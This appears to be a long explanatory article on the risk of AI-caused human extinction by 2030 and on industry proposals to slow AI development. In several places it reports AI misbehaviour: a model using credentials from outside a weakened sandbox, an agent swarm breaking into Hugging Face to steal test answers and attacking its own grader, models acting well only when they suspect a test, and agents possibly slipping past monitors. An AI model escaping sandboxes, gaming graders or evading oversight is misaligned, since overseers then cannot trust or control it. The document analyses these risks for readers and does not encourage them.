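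In November, Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, as low. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports one of the test results. When Anthropic put models in a sandbox it had deliberately weakened, Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5. If this result carries over to real use, Mythos 5.2 is a large improvement on the models that alarmed people in the summer.

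Neither result settles the question for superintelligence. Chen's study shows that AI can fix known faults, but the agents had a test for each one, so they could try a method, measure the result and try again. The most worrying fault in a superintelligence would be one that nobody had a test for, or one that the system concealed during tests. Developers would have to find such a fault before AI could fix it this way. A small model is also unlikely to understand its training well enough to deceive the people training it.

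The rating of Mythos 5.2 has a related weakness. Suspicion of being tested appeared in the model's output more often than in that of other recent Claude models, and Anthropic acknowledged that this makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. The UK AI Security Institute (2026), in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, found that a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Good behaviour in a suspected test does not show whether a model would behave as well at other times. The rating also covers only one model with its present abilities, so it is consistent with Hubinger's estimate for the next decade.

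Self-improvement could make matters worse. The Decoder reported Anthropic's warning that occasional flaws might build up from one generation of models to the next, becoming more common and harder to understand until people lost control. The company was least certain whether anyone could solve alignment in that scenario. The flaws could equally well diminish if each generation were better than the last at finding them. No experiment has yet run long enough to show which would happen.

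Anthropic reported that about 6% of its research computing power went to safety in one week in July. For the computing power used by AI doing the research itself, the share was 12%. The true shares are probably somewhat higher, because Anthropic counted work that helped both safety and capabilities as capabilities. Computing power may also understate the effort going into safety, since safety research tends to need less of it than training a frontier model.

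### Could people stop it?

At present, people can shut down AI systems. OpenAI shut down the research model that broke into Hugging Face, and nothing suggests that the model resisted. It is unclear whether people could also shut down a system that was better than any person at hacking, planning and persuasion, and that might have copied itself elsewhere before anyone noticed a problem.

Human supervision of AI agents is already thin. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at once on Anthropic's main internal platform, and they made more than a billion decisions over the month. An automatic monitor blocked about one action in 47,000. A second monitor flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and about 50 of those reached a human reviewer. No company could hire enough people to read everything, so reviewers have to rely mostly on AI to decide what they see. If the monitors share a flaw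 with the agents, or the agents learn to get past them, the reviewers may never find out.

The mathematical results that OpenAI released from an internal model on 6 October are a milder example of the same difficulty. The next day, the company withdrew three manuscripts after finding a sign error that undermined one argument and the work that depended on it. It also revised fourteen others. Mathematics is among the easiest fields for catching such errors because a computer can check a formal proof, but most research on how to train or align a model has no equivalent check.

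People would still have some advantages. Advanced models run in large data centres that use enormous amounts of electricity and need constant maintenance. A company or government that noticed a problem early could cut the power. The fourth link therefore depends heavily on warning time. If a dangerous system makes clumsy attempts at first, as the models did in the summer, people will probably have several chances to respond, but they might have none if the system is clever enough to wait. Competition between companies makes a late response more likely, because a company that shuts down a leading model on mere suspicion could lose its lead.

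### Would everyone die?

This is the least supported link, and the claim of extinction depends on it. A superintelligence could take control of the world and leave people alive but with no say in what happened next, or it could kill a great many people and leave survivors. Neither catastrophe would make Coxon's sentence true, although much writing on AI risk groups both with extinction.

The argument that AI could cause human extinction begins with the claim that almost any large goal needs land, energy and materials that people are using. People could also try to switch the AI off or build a rival to it. A sufficiently powerful AI that did not value human life would then have reasons to kill people and no reason to spare them. It could do so, for example, by designing several diseases and releasing them at once.

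The best objection to the 2030 date is that AI depends on people to run power stations, mine metals, make chips and repair data centres. A system that killed everyone before it had robots to replace them would soon stop working. An AI that planned ahead would therefore have good reason to keep people alive until it could do without them, and building an industrial base that runs without people would normally take decades. A superintelligence might do it much faster, but even if it appeared in 2027 or 2028, it would have to finish within two or three years to cause extinction by the end of 2030. An AI that did not plan ahead, or did not care about its own survival, would not have this reason to wait, but it would also be less capable of defeating everyone.

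People also live almost everywhere, including on remote islands and at research stations with months of supplies. Killing the last few thousand would be a very different task from killing 90% of the population. Someone could accept every earlier step in the argument and still think human extinction by the end of 2030 is unlikely.

### What do surveys of AI researchers show?

Surveys suggest that many AI researchers take the risk of extinction seriously, but provide little evidence about when it might happen. In 2022 AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, surveyed people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. It received 738 replies, a response rate of 17%. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

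*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Katja Grace and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger survey from autumn 2023. It drew replies from 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading venues, a response rate of about 15%. The median answer to the same question was again 5%. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. The survey was three years old when Coxon resigned, and it predates nearly all of the progress described above.

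Neither survey shows what researchers think about 2030. The main question had no deadline, and another version asked about the next 100 years. The question also combined extinction with humans permanently losing power, so a respondent who expected people to survive under the control of machines would have given a high answer. About 85% of the researchers did not reply, and they may have been less interested in the subject, or less worried about it, than those who did.

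The answers also changed with the wording in ways that are hard to defend, so experts in building AI evidently do not have settled estimates for a survey to record. When the question specified that the catastrophe came from people's inability to control AI, the median rose to 10%, though this is only one of the ways AI could cause it. Respondents put a 50% chance on machines outperforming people at every task by 2047, but on machines being able to take over every occupation only by 2116, 69 years later, though the two events are nearly the same.

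### What does a 10% risk over ten years mean for 2030?

Hubinger's "more than 10%" covers ten years, so it needs some arithmetic before anyone can compare it with Coxon's deadline. Suppose that the risk is exactly 10% and that the yearly rate, r, never changes. Humanity then has a 90% chance of surviving all ten years:

(1 − r)^10 = 0.9, so r = 1 − 0.9^(1/10) ≈ 1.05% a year

From Coxon's resignation to the end of 2030 is about 4.3 years:

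1 − 0.9^(4.3/10) ≈ 4.4%

However, a constant rate describes this danger poorly. Hardly anyone thinks current models could kill everybody, so the risk should stay close to zero until much more powerful systems exist and then rise sharply. The same 10% therefore implies very different risks by 2030 depending on when those systems are built.

| Pattern of risk | Yearly risk to the end of 2030 | Yearly risk afterwards | Total by the end of 2030 |
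|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1.05% | 1.05% | 4.4% |
| Four times higher before 2031 | 1.8% | 0.5% | 7.6% |
| Four times higher after 2030 | 0.4% | 1.5% | 1.7% |

The second row roughly fits someone who expects superintelligence in 2027 and thinks the first few years with it are the most dangerous. The third row, or a more extreme version of it, fits someone who shares Erdil's median of 2040. Two people who agree on Hubinger's figure can therefore differ by more than a factor of four on Coxon's.

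None of these numbers is a measurement, because there is no record of past cases of superintelligence to base them on. An insurer can estimate a driver's chance of an accident because it has counted the accidents of millions of similar drivers. A forecast of extinction also can't be checked if it comes true, because nobody will be alive to check it.

Forecasters have a record on the earlier links, and in 2026 many underestimated the speed of progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, noted that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration. In August, even the most bullish forecaster at the AI Futures Project had given less than a 4% chance to a pace as fast as METR reported. These mistakes are a good reason to take short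 timelines seriously, but they have little bearing on whether a superintelligence would kill people, which nobody has a record of forecasting.

### The case for a far lower figure

The most persuasive sceptical case accepts nearly all the data showing that AI is advancing quickly, but argues that this progress is only a small part of what extinction would require. AI has improved most where a computer can check the answer. Agents remain unreliable at ordinary research inside the companies that make them, and the models in Epoch AI's test came nowhere near a recent human invention. A shortage of chips may slow progress. Even without one, developers have been getting better at correcting the faults they can see, they can still switch their models off, and the physical work of replacing humanity is slow. All five links in the chain leading to extinction would have to hold within about four years.

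The table gives invented but defensible figures for a worried person and for a sceptic. It combines the first two links, and each figure is conditional on the rows above it having come true.

| Link | Worried | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence before 2031 | 80% | 25% |
| It has dangerous aims that its makers did not intend | 60% | 30% |
| People cannot stop it | 60% | 20% |
| Everyone dies before 2031 | 40% | 20% |
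| All of these | 11.5% | 0.3% |

The sceptic's 25% for the first row is slightly above Erdil's estimate for 2029, to allow for two more years. The two totals differ by a factor of nearly 40. The first row, which has almost all of the measurements, accounts for only a factor of about three. The other three rows together account for a factor of twelve, and they rest largely on argument.

New data on the speed of AI progress is therefore unlikely to end the disagreement. Even if AI research runs away in 2027 and the sceptic adopts the worried person's 80%, the sceptic's total rises only to about 1%. To go much higher, the sceptic would need a reason to think that people would lose control of the resulting AI and that losing control would kill everyone.

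## What slowdown did the heads of the AI companies propose?

On Saturday 12 September, four days after Coxon resigned, Dario Amodei published an essay on his personal website asking the whole industry to slow down. Altman and Elon Musk publicly agreed within hours. The essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), proposed that companies keep improving their models, but more slowly, and that outsiders check what they are doing. The outside checks were the only part that anyone firmly promised. Amodei committed Anthropic to letting independent evaluators work inside the company, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same, but neither man promised a particular pace.

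### Amodei's reasons

Amodei wrote that two things had changed his mind over the previous few months. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. He acknowledged that this recursive self-improvement was also starting at Anthropic, which already relied on Claude for a good part of its research, and thought companies should pursue it "very carefully, if at all".

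The second was the Hugging Face intrusion. Amodei described OpenAI's agents as a swarm that attacked targets nobody had asked it to attack, sacrificed its own members for the group, and tried to hack the program that graded its performance. He also wrote that the targets had nothing to do with the task, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's account that the models broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to their test. But he was surely right that other labs should not dismiss the intrusion as one company's failure, since Anthropic and Meta had also had incidents.

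The intrusion did little damage, so Amodei's argument depends on what a more capable swarm could do if it behaved as badly. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thought this could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and that the possible damage would keep growing after that.

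Amodei's warning is more specific than Coxon's and covers a much nearer period, March to September 2027. It depends on models becoming far better at hacking while their behaviour improves little. Hacking ability has been rising quickly, but Anthropic's later sandbox tests of Mythos 5.2 suggest that behaviour can improve too. Amodei gave no probability and said only that a swarm "could be capable" of the takeover, so he would not be proved wrong if none happened in 2027. Even if he is right, a botnet that size would be a disaster far short of human extinction.

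Amodei also said he had seen little sense in slowing down in 2023, when an open letter called for a pause on giant AI experiments, because he had not known what anyone would do with the extra time. Models then could not act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant degree, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He called current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well. He believed that even an extra year or two of alignment work, before models reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk.

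This is a reasonable answer, but next year's models will presumably be even more instructive, so someone could use the same argument to delay a slowdown again. The extra time would also help only if companies used it well. Amodei wrote that pacing must not become "an empty exercise", but in July Anthropic was using only about 6% of its research computing power for safety.

### What he meant by pacing

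Amodei ruled out a halt to training or to technical progress. Under his plan, companies would take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outsiders would confirm that they had done so. He proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier lab gives a team from an outside organisation, such as METR, ongoing access like an employee's. The team checks that the lab keeps its safety commitments, reports incidents, and helps to assess both finished models and the way the lab trains them.
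2. Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Governments would have to help, because some of the most useful forms of coordination are legally difficult.
3. The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as this is possible, while taking seriously the difficulty of verifying that everyone complies.

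Anthropic could start on the evaluators by itself, and Amodei committed the company to doing so. He wanted governments to require its rivals to do the same.

Evaluators matter to a slowdown because a lab that promises to slow down has to convince its competitors, who cannot see inside it, that it is keeping the promise. Amodei admitted that Anthropic's own publications, which run to hundreds of pages, could not provide that assurance because "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, singled out that line as an admission that a long report is not necessarily complete.

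Access to the training process is probably the most valuable part of the pledge, because an evaluator who tested only released models would miss what happens before release. OpenAI found that its own training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their surroundings, and a lab can use a powerful model internally for months before releasing it.

The limits on progress are much vaguer. Amodei did not say in his three-step outline how to measure "the rate of unchecked AI progress", and the obvious measures have loopholes. For example, a company that found more efficient training methods could keep improving its models under a cap on computing power.

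Amodei (2026) was somewhat more specific at the end of November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* outlined legislation that would include risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, and "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement". That brought him closer to Coxon's minimum request, though a limit on "full" self-improvement could still allow a great deal short of that. He still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but added that Anthropic would stop if it ever concluded that nobody could build AI safely.

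### How China limits the slowdown

Amodei wrote that the slowdown should be "limited by the lead" that American companies hold over authoritarian regimes, because otherwise projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party would pull ahead, as quoted in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026). He feared that those projects would take alignment risks that US companies were "carefully preventing". Even if those projects avoided disaster, he wrote, China could then dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

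The American labs' lead therefore limits how much time they can take for extra caution. If they were nine months ahead, they could take at most nine months, but Amodei wanted a year or two. Unless the lead is already that long, his plan depends on making it longer.

To do that, he asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment for making them, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres outside China, according to Stan (2026) in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. He also wanted to stop unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the output of someone else's. Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quoted his prediction that such measures, if well executed, would widen America's lead significantly over the next three to five years.

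China's commerce ministry called the essay more evidence of an American pursuit of "technological hegemony". Stan noted that the ministry was treating a chief executive's blog post as White House policy. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology policy observer, told the Global Times that Amodei was contradicting himself by asking for China's cooperation while trying to slow China down. The Global Times is a state newspaper with an obvious interest in attacking export controls, but the difficulty Xiang identified is real, because a government has little reason to join a slowdown if it expects the other side to use the time to get further ahead. Amodei's supporters could reply that China will bargain more seriously if it is behind, and nobody knows which effect would be stronger.

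Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agreed with Amodei that the United States could not simply stop while China continued, but thought Amodei had asserted that a Chinese lead would be dangerous without showing why. A country can be ahead on model benchmarks and behind in robotics or manufacturing, and to field a fleet of drones it needs factories, minerals and trained soldiers as well as a good model. Bauschard also noted that Amodei warns of AI escaping human control, yet treats it as a tool that obeys governments when he writes about China. A large American lead might provoke a conflict if Chinese leaders decided to act against Taiwan or disrupt American AI development while they still could.

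Shultz objected to the words "carefully preventing". After the summer's intrusions, it is hard to disagree with him.

The AI Futures Project criticised Amodei from the other side. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead. On this view, the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international deal. It should resume, as slowly as it safely could, only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race. The two sides disagree largely about how hard alignment is. The American lead might be long enough for a year or two of extra work, but no plausible lead would be long enough for ten.

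### Altman's and Musk's replies

Altman answered on X the same day. "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier", he wrote, adding that this had been a primary topic of discussion at OpenAI in recent weeks. He called independent evaluators with employee-like access "a great idea", promised that "we will do the same", and said that OpenAI would have more to share soon. In the four-sentence post, reprinted in *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Wheatley, 2026), Altman named no evaluator or starting date and did not mention China or limits on progress.

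Altman's agreement was less of a reversal than it may have looked, because he had been talking about slowing down since July and his chief scientist, Pachocki, had called for voluntary slowdowns six days earlier. The promise of access was new. Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, reported that Altman had also told employees that OpenAI was considering slowing its development of AI, which is much weaker than saying that it needed to.

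Musk replied "Dario is right" but promised nothing. According to Gibson, he then recalled his own warnings over the years and repeated his belief that artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most kinds of work) is a greater risk to humanity than nuclear weapons. Grech (2026), in *Dario Is Right*, observed that Musk gave up nothing by saying this and that he had also signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause. Musk founded xAI the same year, so his agreement is poor evidence of what his company will do.

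*'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the head of Google DeepMind had also agreed by that night. Jensen Huang of Nvidia had dissented two days before the essay appeared, and his company would sell fewer chips if its customers slowed down.

The table compares the replies with what Coxon had asked for.

| | Who would slow? | By how much? | Who would check? | Is a ban included? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
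| Coxon | US labs first, then other countries | At a minimum, labs would stop using powerful internal models to speed up work on the next ones | Not specified in the thread | Yes, as a possibility: a temporary ban on improving capabilities |
| Amodei | Labs in democracies, then other countries, including China | Enough for safety work to keep up, but by no more than the lead over China | Independent evaluators inside each lab | No |
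| Altman | "We", with no further detail | Not stated | Independent evaluators inside OpenAI | Not mentioned |
| Musk | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not mentioned |

Coxon and Amodei both feared recursive self-improvement, wanted American labs to coordinate, and thought China would eventually have to take part. But Coxon asked for a minimum slowdown, while Amodei set a maximum. Amodei's plan also describes checking in far more detail, which Coxon had hardly discussed.

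### Slowing down alone

Anthropic had once promised to stop by itself if necessary, but it dropped that voluntary pledge in February 2026 for fear of handing the lead to less cautious rivals. Amodei's essay is consistent with that decision, because he asked for a slowdown that his competitors would share. But the withdrawal is a reason to doubt the evaluator pledge, which was also voluntary.

Both companies paused some of their work that summer while they dealt with the intrusions, without waiting for others to do the same. But OpenAI began training a more powerful model only two days after publishing its technical report.

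These pauses show that a lab can stop to investigate a particular fault, but they are much weaker evidence about whether it would slow down for a year because of a fault that nobody has found yet. Customers and regulators expect an investigation after a break-in, and the investigation eventually ends. A company that slows down indefinitely can't tell how far its rivals will get in the meantime.

### An invented example with two companies

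A simple model from game theory illustrates the problem. Suppose there are only two companies, A and B, and each must choose to pace or to race. The numbers below are invented. Each stands for everything a company cares about, including profit and safety.

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | A gets 3.25, B gets 3.25 | A gets −4.5, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets −4.5 | A gets −2, B gets −2 |

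If B paces, A gets 3.25 by pacing and 4 by racing, so it gains 0.75 by racing. If B races, A gets −4.5 by pacing and −2 by racing, so it gains 2.5 by racing. A therefore does better by racing, whatever it expects B to do. B is in the same position, so both race and get −2, although each would have got 3.25 if both had paced. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Now suppose a company that races faces an expected penalty, p, equal to the chance that someone catches it multiplied by what it then loses.

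- If the other company paces, racing is worth 4 − p. This is less than 3.25 when p is above 0.75.
- If the other company races, racing is worth −2 − p. This is less than −4.5 when p is above 2.5.

Once the expected penalty exceeds 0.75, joint pacing is stable, because neither company gains by breaking away from it. Above 2.5, pacing is best whatever the other company does. Between the two figures, joint racing is stable as well, so the result depends on trust. If A thinks B will pace with probability q, A does better by pacing when:

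q > (2.5 − p) / 1.75

A has to be at least 86% sure of B if the expected penalty is 1, but only 29% sure if it is 2. A modest penalty that works between companies that trust each other can therefore fail where that trust is missing, and the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic have competed bitterly for years.

Evaluators can make it more likely that someone notices a company racing, and they can reassure its rivals when it isn't. But someone also has to penalise racing, or the expected penalty is zero even with perfect detection. If evaluators catch racing half the time, a company must lose more than 1.5 when caught for joint pacing to be stable, and more than 5 for pacing to be best in every case.

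The most hopeful of the model's many omissions is that real companies choose repeatedly, so a company that cheats today may face a racing rival from then on. With these payoffs, a company that cheats gains 0.75 once and then loses 5.25 in every later round. If each company could see what the other had done, even one that valued each round at only an eighth of the one before would have no reason to cheat. Recursive self-improvement may undermine this, because a company that expects one burst of progress to put it permanently ahead has no reason to worry about later rounds.

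There are also more than two labs, they are not equally strong, and one that stayed outside the agreement could make it fail for the others. Pacing is a matter of degree, so companies could disagree about whether one of them had broken the agreement. The payoffs leave out the public, who would bear most of the risk.

The model also assumes that a company does very well if it races alone. Someone who believes what Coxon reported may doubt this, since human extinction would kill the company's own staff and shareholders too. If that danger brought the payoff for racing alone below 3.25, each company would prefer to pace as long as it trusted the other to do so, even without a penalty. The labs' fear of extinction should therefore make an agreement between them easier. A company might still not want to slow down alone, because it might expect its rival to cause the catastrophe anyway.

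### Who would enforce it?

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff. Dave Karpf, who has spent years writing about technology executives' manifestos, thought the comparison failed. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) pointed out that bank supervisors have an effect only because serious government penalties back them up. Amodei had proposed a way to detect violations but no penalty for them.

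*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is not meaningfully independent, and has only such authority over Anthropic as the company could take away. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works out of a research centre that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges wrote that an accountant with such ties to a client would probably have to step aside.

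Anthropic responded to some of these doubts on 15 October, when it announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and was in early talks with Hugging Face. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets out what Anthropic expects of evaluators. They must have expertise, including an understanding of how a test can mislead, and they must be independent, which rules out holding equity in the company they evaluate.

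Using several evaluators partly addresses the complaint about METR's size, and a ban on equity removes the most obvious conflict of interest. Neither measure deals with friendships, and Anthropic could still end the arrangement. Anthropic also has some control over what the public sees, as its redactions to METR's report that autumn showed. It says some information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, which is a fair reason for some secrecy.

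Evaluators with no legal powers can still penalize a company by publishing their findings. One damning report could cost a company billions of dollars if it is about to sell shares, so evaluators may have more influence before a company goes public than after.

Only governments could impose anything stronger, and Amodei asked them to make evaluators compulsory. The US government had shown in June that it could act when, according to Parekh, it took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days. But President Trump rejected pacing almost as soon as Amodei proposed it, and Grech noted that Trump framed it as a gift to China. In *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*, Mok (2026) set aside the talk of slowing down and wrote that the week had been as much about competition with China and deadlock in Washington as about how little even the best experts know about AI.

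### Would an agreement be legal?

Competition law normally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. Such agreements usually leave customers paying more and waiting longer for something better. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed that none of them would train a more capable model before a certain date, a court could treat the agreement as a cartel. Sharing safety test results is much less legally risky, but it also slows companies down much less. Amodei presumably had this legal risk in mind when he wrote that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging".

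One solution would be to exempt safety agreements from the law. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the industry's request for such an exemption a ruse and proposed their own way to structure safety talks until Washington provides real leadership. Their suspicion is understandable, because companies that may lawfully discuss how fast to improve their products could easily discuss prices and customers too, and a slowdown agreed among today's leading companies could shut out newcomers.

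But the legal problem is real, even if it is also a pretext. A lab's lawyers would be right to worry about a written agreement with a competitor that both will delay a model. An exemption could cover only limits that a regulator had approved and published. Better still, Congress could set the limits itself, so the labs would not have to agree on anything among themselves. Amodei moved in that direction in November, when he proposed principles for legislation.

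### Whose interests would it serve?

Anthropic had a good deal to gain from a slowdown in September. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) pointed out that the company was winning the race that Amodei wanted to slow. It had made a profit for two consecutive quarters and was preparing to sell shares while boasting of a $30 trillion market. Karpf welcomed Amodei's point that commercial incentives drive a race to the bottom, but did not think the industry could restrain itself. He noted that Amodei was very concerned about the danger, but not enough to delay the listing.

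Amodei wrote openly that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He also claimed in November that Anthropic had many times given up revenue, or substantial parts of its lead, for its mission. By his account, a leading company that behaves well can push its rivals to do the same, because job candidates and customers start asking them why they don't. Altman's reply gives this some support, since OpenAI matched the evaluator pledge within hours, though it is easy to match a promise on the day it appears.

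Whether slower progress would make the world safer does not depend on Amodei's motives. But the charge of self-interest is a good reason to care about the plan's details and to be wary of letting the leading companies write them. A rule that limited only the release of models would suit a leading company well, because it could keep using its best models privately. The leading company would lose the most from a limit on using AI to speed up AI research.

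The political theorist Hélène Landemore wanted to take the decision away from companies. Amodei had written that society must have a say in how people use AI, but his three-step plan gives the work to companies, evaluators and governments. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) proposed a citizens' assembly that would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of both the labs and national governments. This would answer Coxon's complaint that a private company should not be launching this gamble from its Slack. The assembly would have no more power than METR to make a lab obey unless national governments agreed to enforce its decisions.

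## Were Altman's San Francisco remarks a reply to Coxon?

Altman was probably not replying to Coxon in particular. He made the remarks on 15 September in a conversation with Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, at Dreamforce, the software company's annual conference. His most quoted sentence, that the world is "right to be afraid", was about AI companies gaining too much power, a fear he had been voicing since August. Coxon had helped start the public argument that Altman was joining, but Altman most directly challenged Amodei's position.

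### Two ways AI could go badly

The day before the conference, Altman wrote on X that "there are two ways AI progress could go very badly". Scribner (2026) quoted both in *Sam Altman reveals the 2 AI threats that scare him most*. In the first, humans lose control of AI, which Altman called "unacceptable". He wrote that safety and alignment techniques had to stay ahead of what models can do. In the second, one person, company or country uses AI to gain enormous power. He wrote that the results could be "extremely dystopian" if a person or company used it to impose a worldview on everyone else. He hoped for a "narrow middle path" on which neither AI nor a small group of people gains too much control.

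The path is narrow because protection against one danger can make the other worse. If governments let only a few closely watched companies build powerful AI, someone is more likely to notice a model misbehaving, but those companies become very powerful. If anybody may build it, power is spread more widely, but any careless developer can lose control of a model. Coxon's thread was almost entirely about loss of control. The passages Scribner quoted from Altman's post do not mention extinction, although a loss of control could lead to it.

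On the morning of the conference, Fortune published an interview with Altman, *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026). He said that OpenAI should not train or deploy a model unless it could make a credible safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough. The case would have to show that people could control and monitor the model and that it was aligned with their intentions. Until OpenAI could make one, he said, it had to be willing to pause, slow down or hold back a release.

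This rule covers training as well as release, so a company that followed it would have to refuse the kind of poorly understood training run that Coxon warned about at the end of his thread. But a company that writes and approves its own safety case will be inclined to find it convincing. According to Pachocki, OpenAI's monitoring was also becoming less reliable, so an honest case was getting harder to make. OpenAI had nevertheless begun in August to train a model more powerful than Astra.

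### The conversation with Benioff

Benioff asked Altman what was behind the past few days. Altman answered that people had been talking about the risks for some time, but that the models had come further and faster than anyone expected, according to *“The world is right to be afraid,” Sam Altman says* (Constantin, 2026). He said the model behind the first ChatGPT "could barely carry on a conversation", and that models were now proving Millennium Prize problems. He repeated the two dangers from his post, calling the first "a loss of control accident".

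Altman called the Hugging Face intrusion the worst accident OpenAI had had. In Constantin's account, he said OpenAI had been testing an older model, although a more capable unreleased one had also taken part. According to *Altman 对话 Benioff*, from the Chinese technology site 钛媒体, he treated the intrusion as a failure of alignment, saying his team had never taught the model that it must not escape, break into other systems or steal the answers, no matter how firmly someone told it to get the top score.

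That explanation is candid, but developers cannot solve the problem by adding rules one at a time, because nobody can list everything a model must not do. Pachocki's idea of value alignment addresses this, since a model with sound principles would not need a separate rule against each kind of theft.

B.T.'s *OpenAI-chef* (2026), a Danish news agency report, quotes Altman as also saying that the intrusion had led to a reset at OpenAI and, he thought, across the whole industry.

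Altman told Benioff that some accidents are unavoidable with any new technology. Reports differ on who brought up aviation as a model for dealing with them. According to 钛媒体, Benioff suggested it and Altman did not respond to it directly. In *Altman：AI行业能够应对安全风险，媒体报道方式令人失望*, written for a Chinese financial news site, 赵 reports that Altman himself explained that accident reports, long experience and federal regulators had made flying safe. Altman wanted AI companies to develop a similar habit of reporting accidents openly.

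Aviation is a good model for incidents like July's, which did little damage and taught the industry a lot. Airlines became safe partly because investigators could study each crash and change the next aircraft. But Coxon warned of an accident that might leave nobody to investigate, so the comparison works only if AI fails in small ways first and companies act on those failures. In October Altman said more bluntly that people who want AI must accept that "some bad things" will happen (Wheatley, 2026, *Sam Altman says people need to accept 'some bad things'*).

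Altman was hardest on other AI companies. He said part of the problem was that some of them promise to be responsible only if their competitors are too, and that the public would much rather hear a company promise to be safe unconditionally. *三位AI巨头CEO同台辩论* (2026), from the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, reports that he added that a conditional promise makes people wonder what the company will do if a rival starts behaving recklessly tomorrow.

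This is a fair criticism of Anthropic, which had dropped its pledge to pause alone. But OpenAI's conduct also depended on its competitors, since it was pursuing recursive self-improvement to stay at the frontier. And three days before the conference, Altman had endorsed Amodei's call for the industry to slow down together.

An unconditional promise is admirable if a company keeps it, but it is the hardest kind to keep while rivals are racing. Rivals and the public therefore have good reason to ask what would happen to a company that broke one.

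Altman's other remarks were reassuring. He was "very confident" that OpenAI and the industry could develop AI safely, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman ‘Confident’ Industry Can Police AI Safety* (2026), a Bloomberg report. He said companies would "slow down or stop" if they could not keep safety well ahead of capabilities. He also told the audience that AI was entering a third stage, after chatbots and agents, in which systems would work in the background and start tasks before anyone asks.

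Altman's audience was mostly Salesforce customers deciding what AI to buy, so he had a commercial reason to sound confident. The third stage also makes the safety question harder, because a system is easier to supervise when it waits for instructions.

### What is the world right to be afraid of?

After the remark about unavoidable accidents, according to 钛媒体, Altman rejected the idea that technology is neutral and then turned to the concentration of power. Constantin quotes him in English describing a real fear that some AI companies "could get too much power", "exert undue influence on the economy" and "push a worldview out on people". His famous sentence came next: "And I think the world is right to be afraid of this."

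"This" plainly refers to the power of AI companies. The danger Altman described is also quite different from Coxon's. A company can use AI to push its worldview on people only if the AI does what the company wants, whereas Coxon feared AI that did not do what anybody wanted.

Many readers would not have learned this from the coverage. *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says ‘the world is right to be afraid’* (Moore, 2026) came fairly close with a headline about fear "of AI influence", but that could as easily mean the influence of the technology as that of the companies. *Sam Altman says world should trust AI firms to keep technology safe* (Martin, 2026) and several other articles presented the fear more broadly.

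| Report | What the world is right to fear, as presented |
|---|---|
| Constantin | A few AI companies gaining too much power |
| 钛媒体 | AI companies gaining too much power |
| Moore | "AI influence", in the headline |
| B.T. | Artificial intelligence in the headline, the power of AI companies in the article |
| 虎嗅网 | Both a loss of control and the power of a few companies |
| 赵 | The potential dangers of AI in general |
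| Martin | AI going wrong |

Martin changed the meaning most. The article quotes Altman as saying that it "doesn't take as much imagination as it used to" to see how AI could go wrong, and then immediately, "I think the world is right to be afraid of this". Altman said both sentences, but B.T. reports them separately, the first alongside the July intrusion and the second alongside the power of AI companies. Putting them together makes "this" appear to mean AI going wrong.

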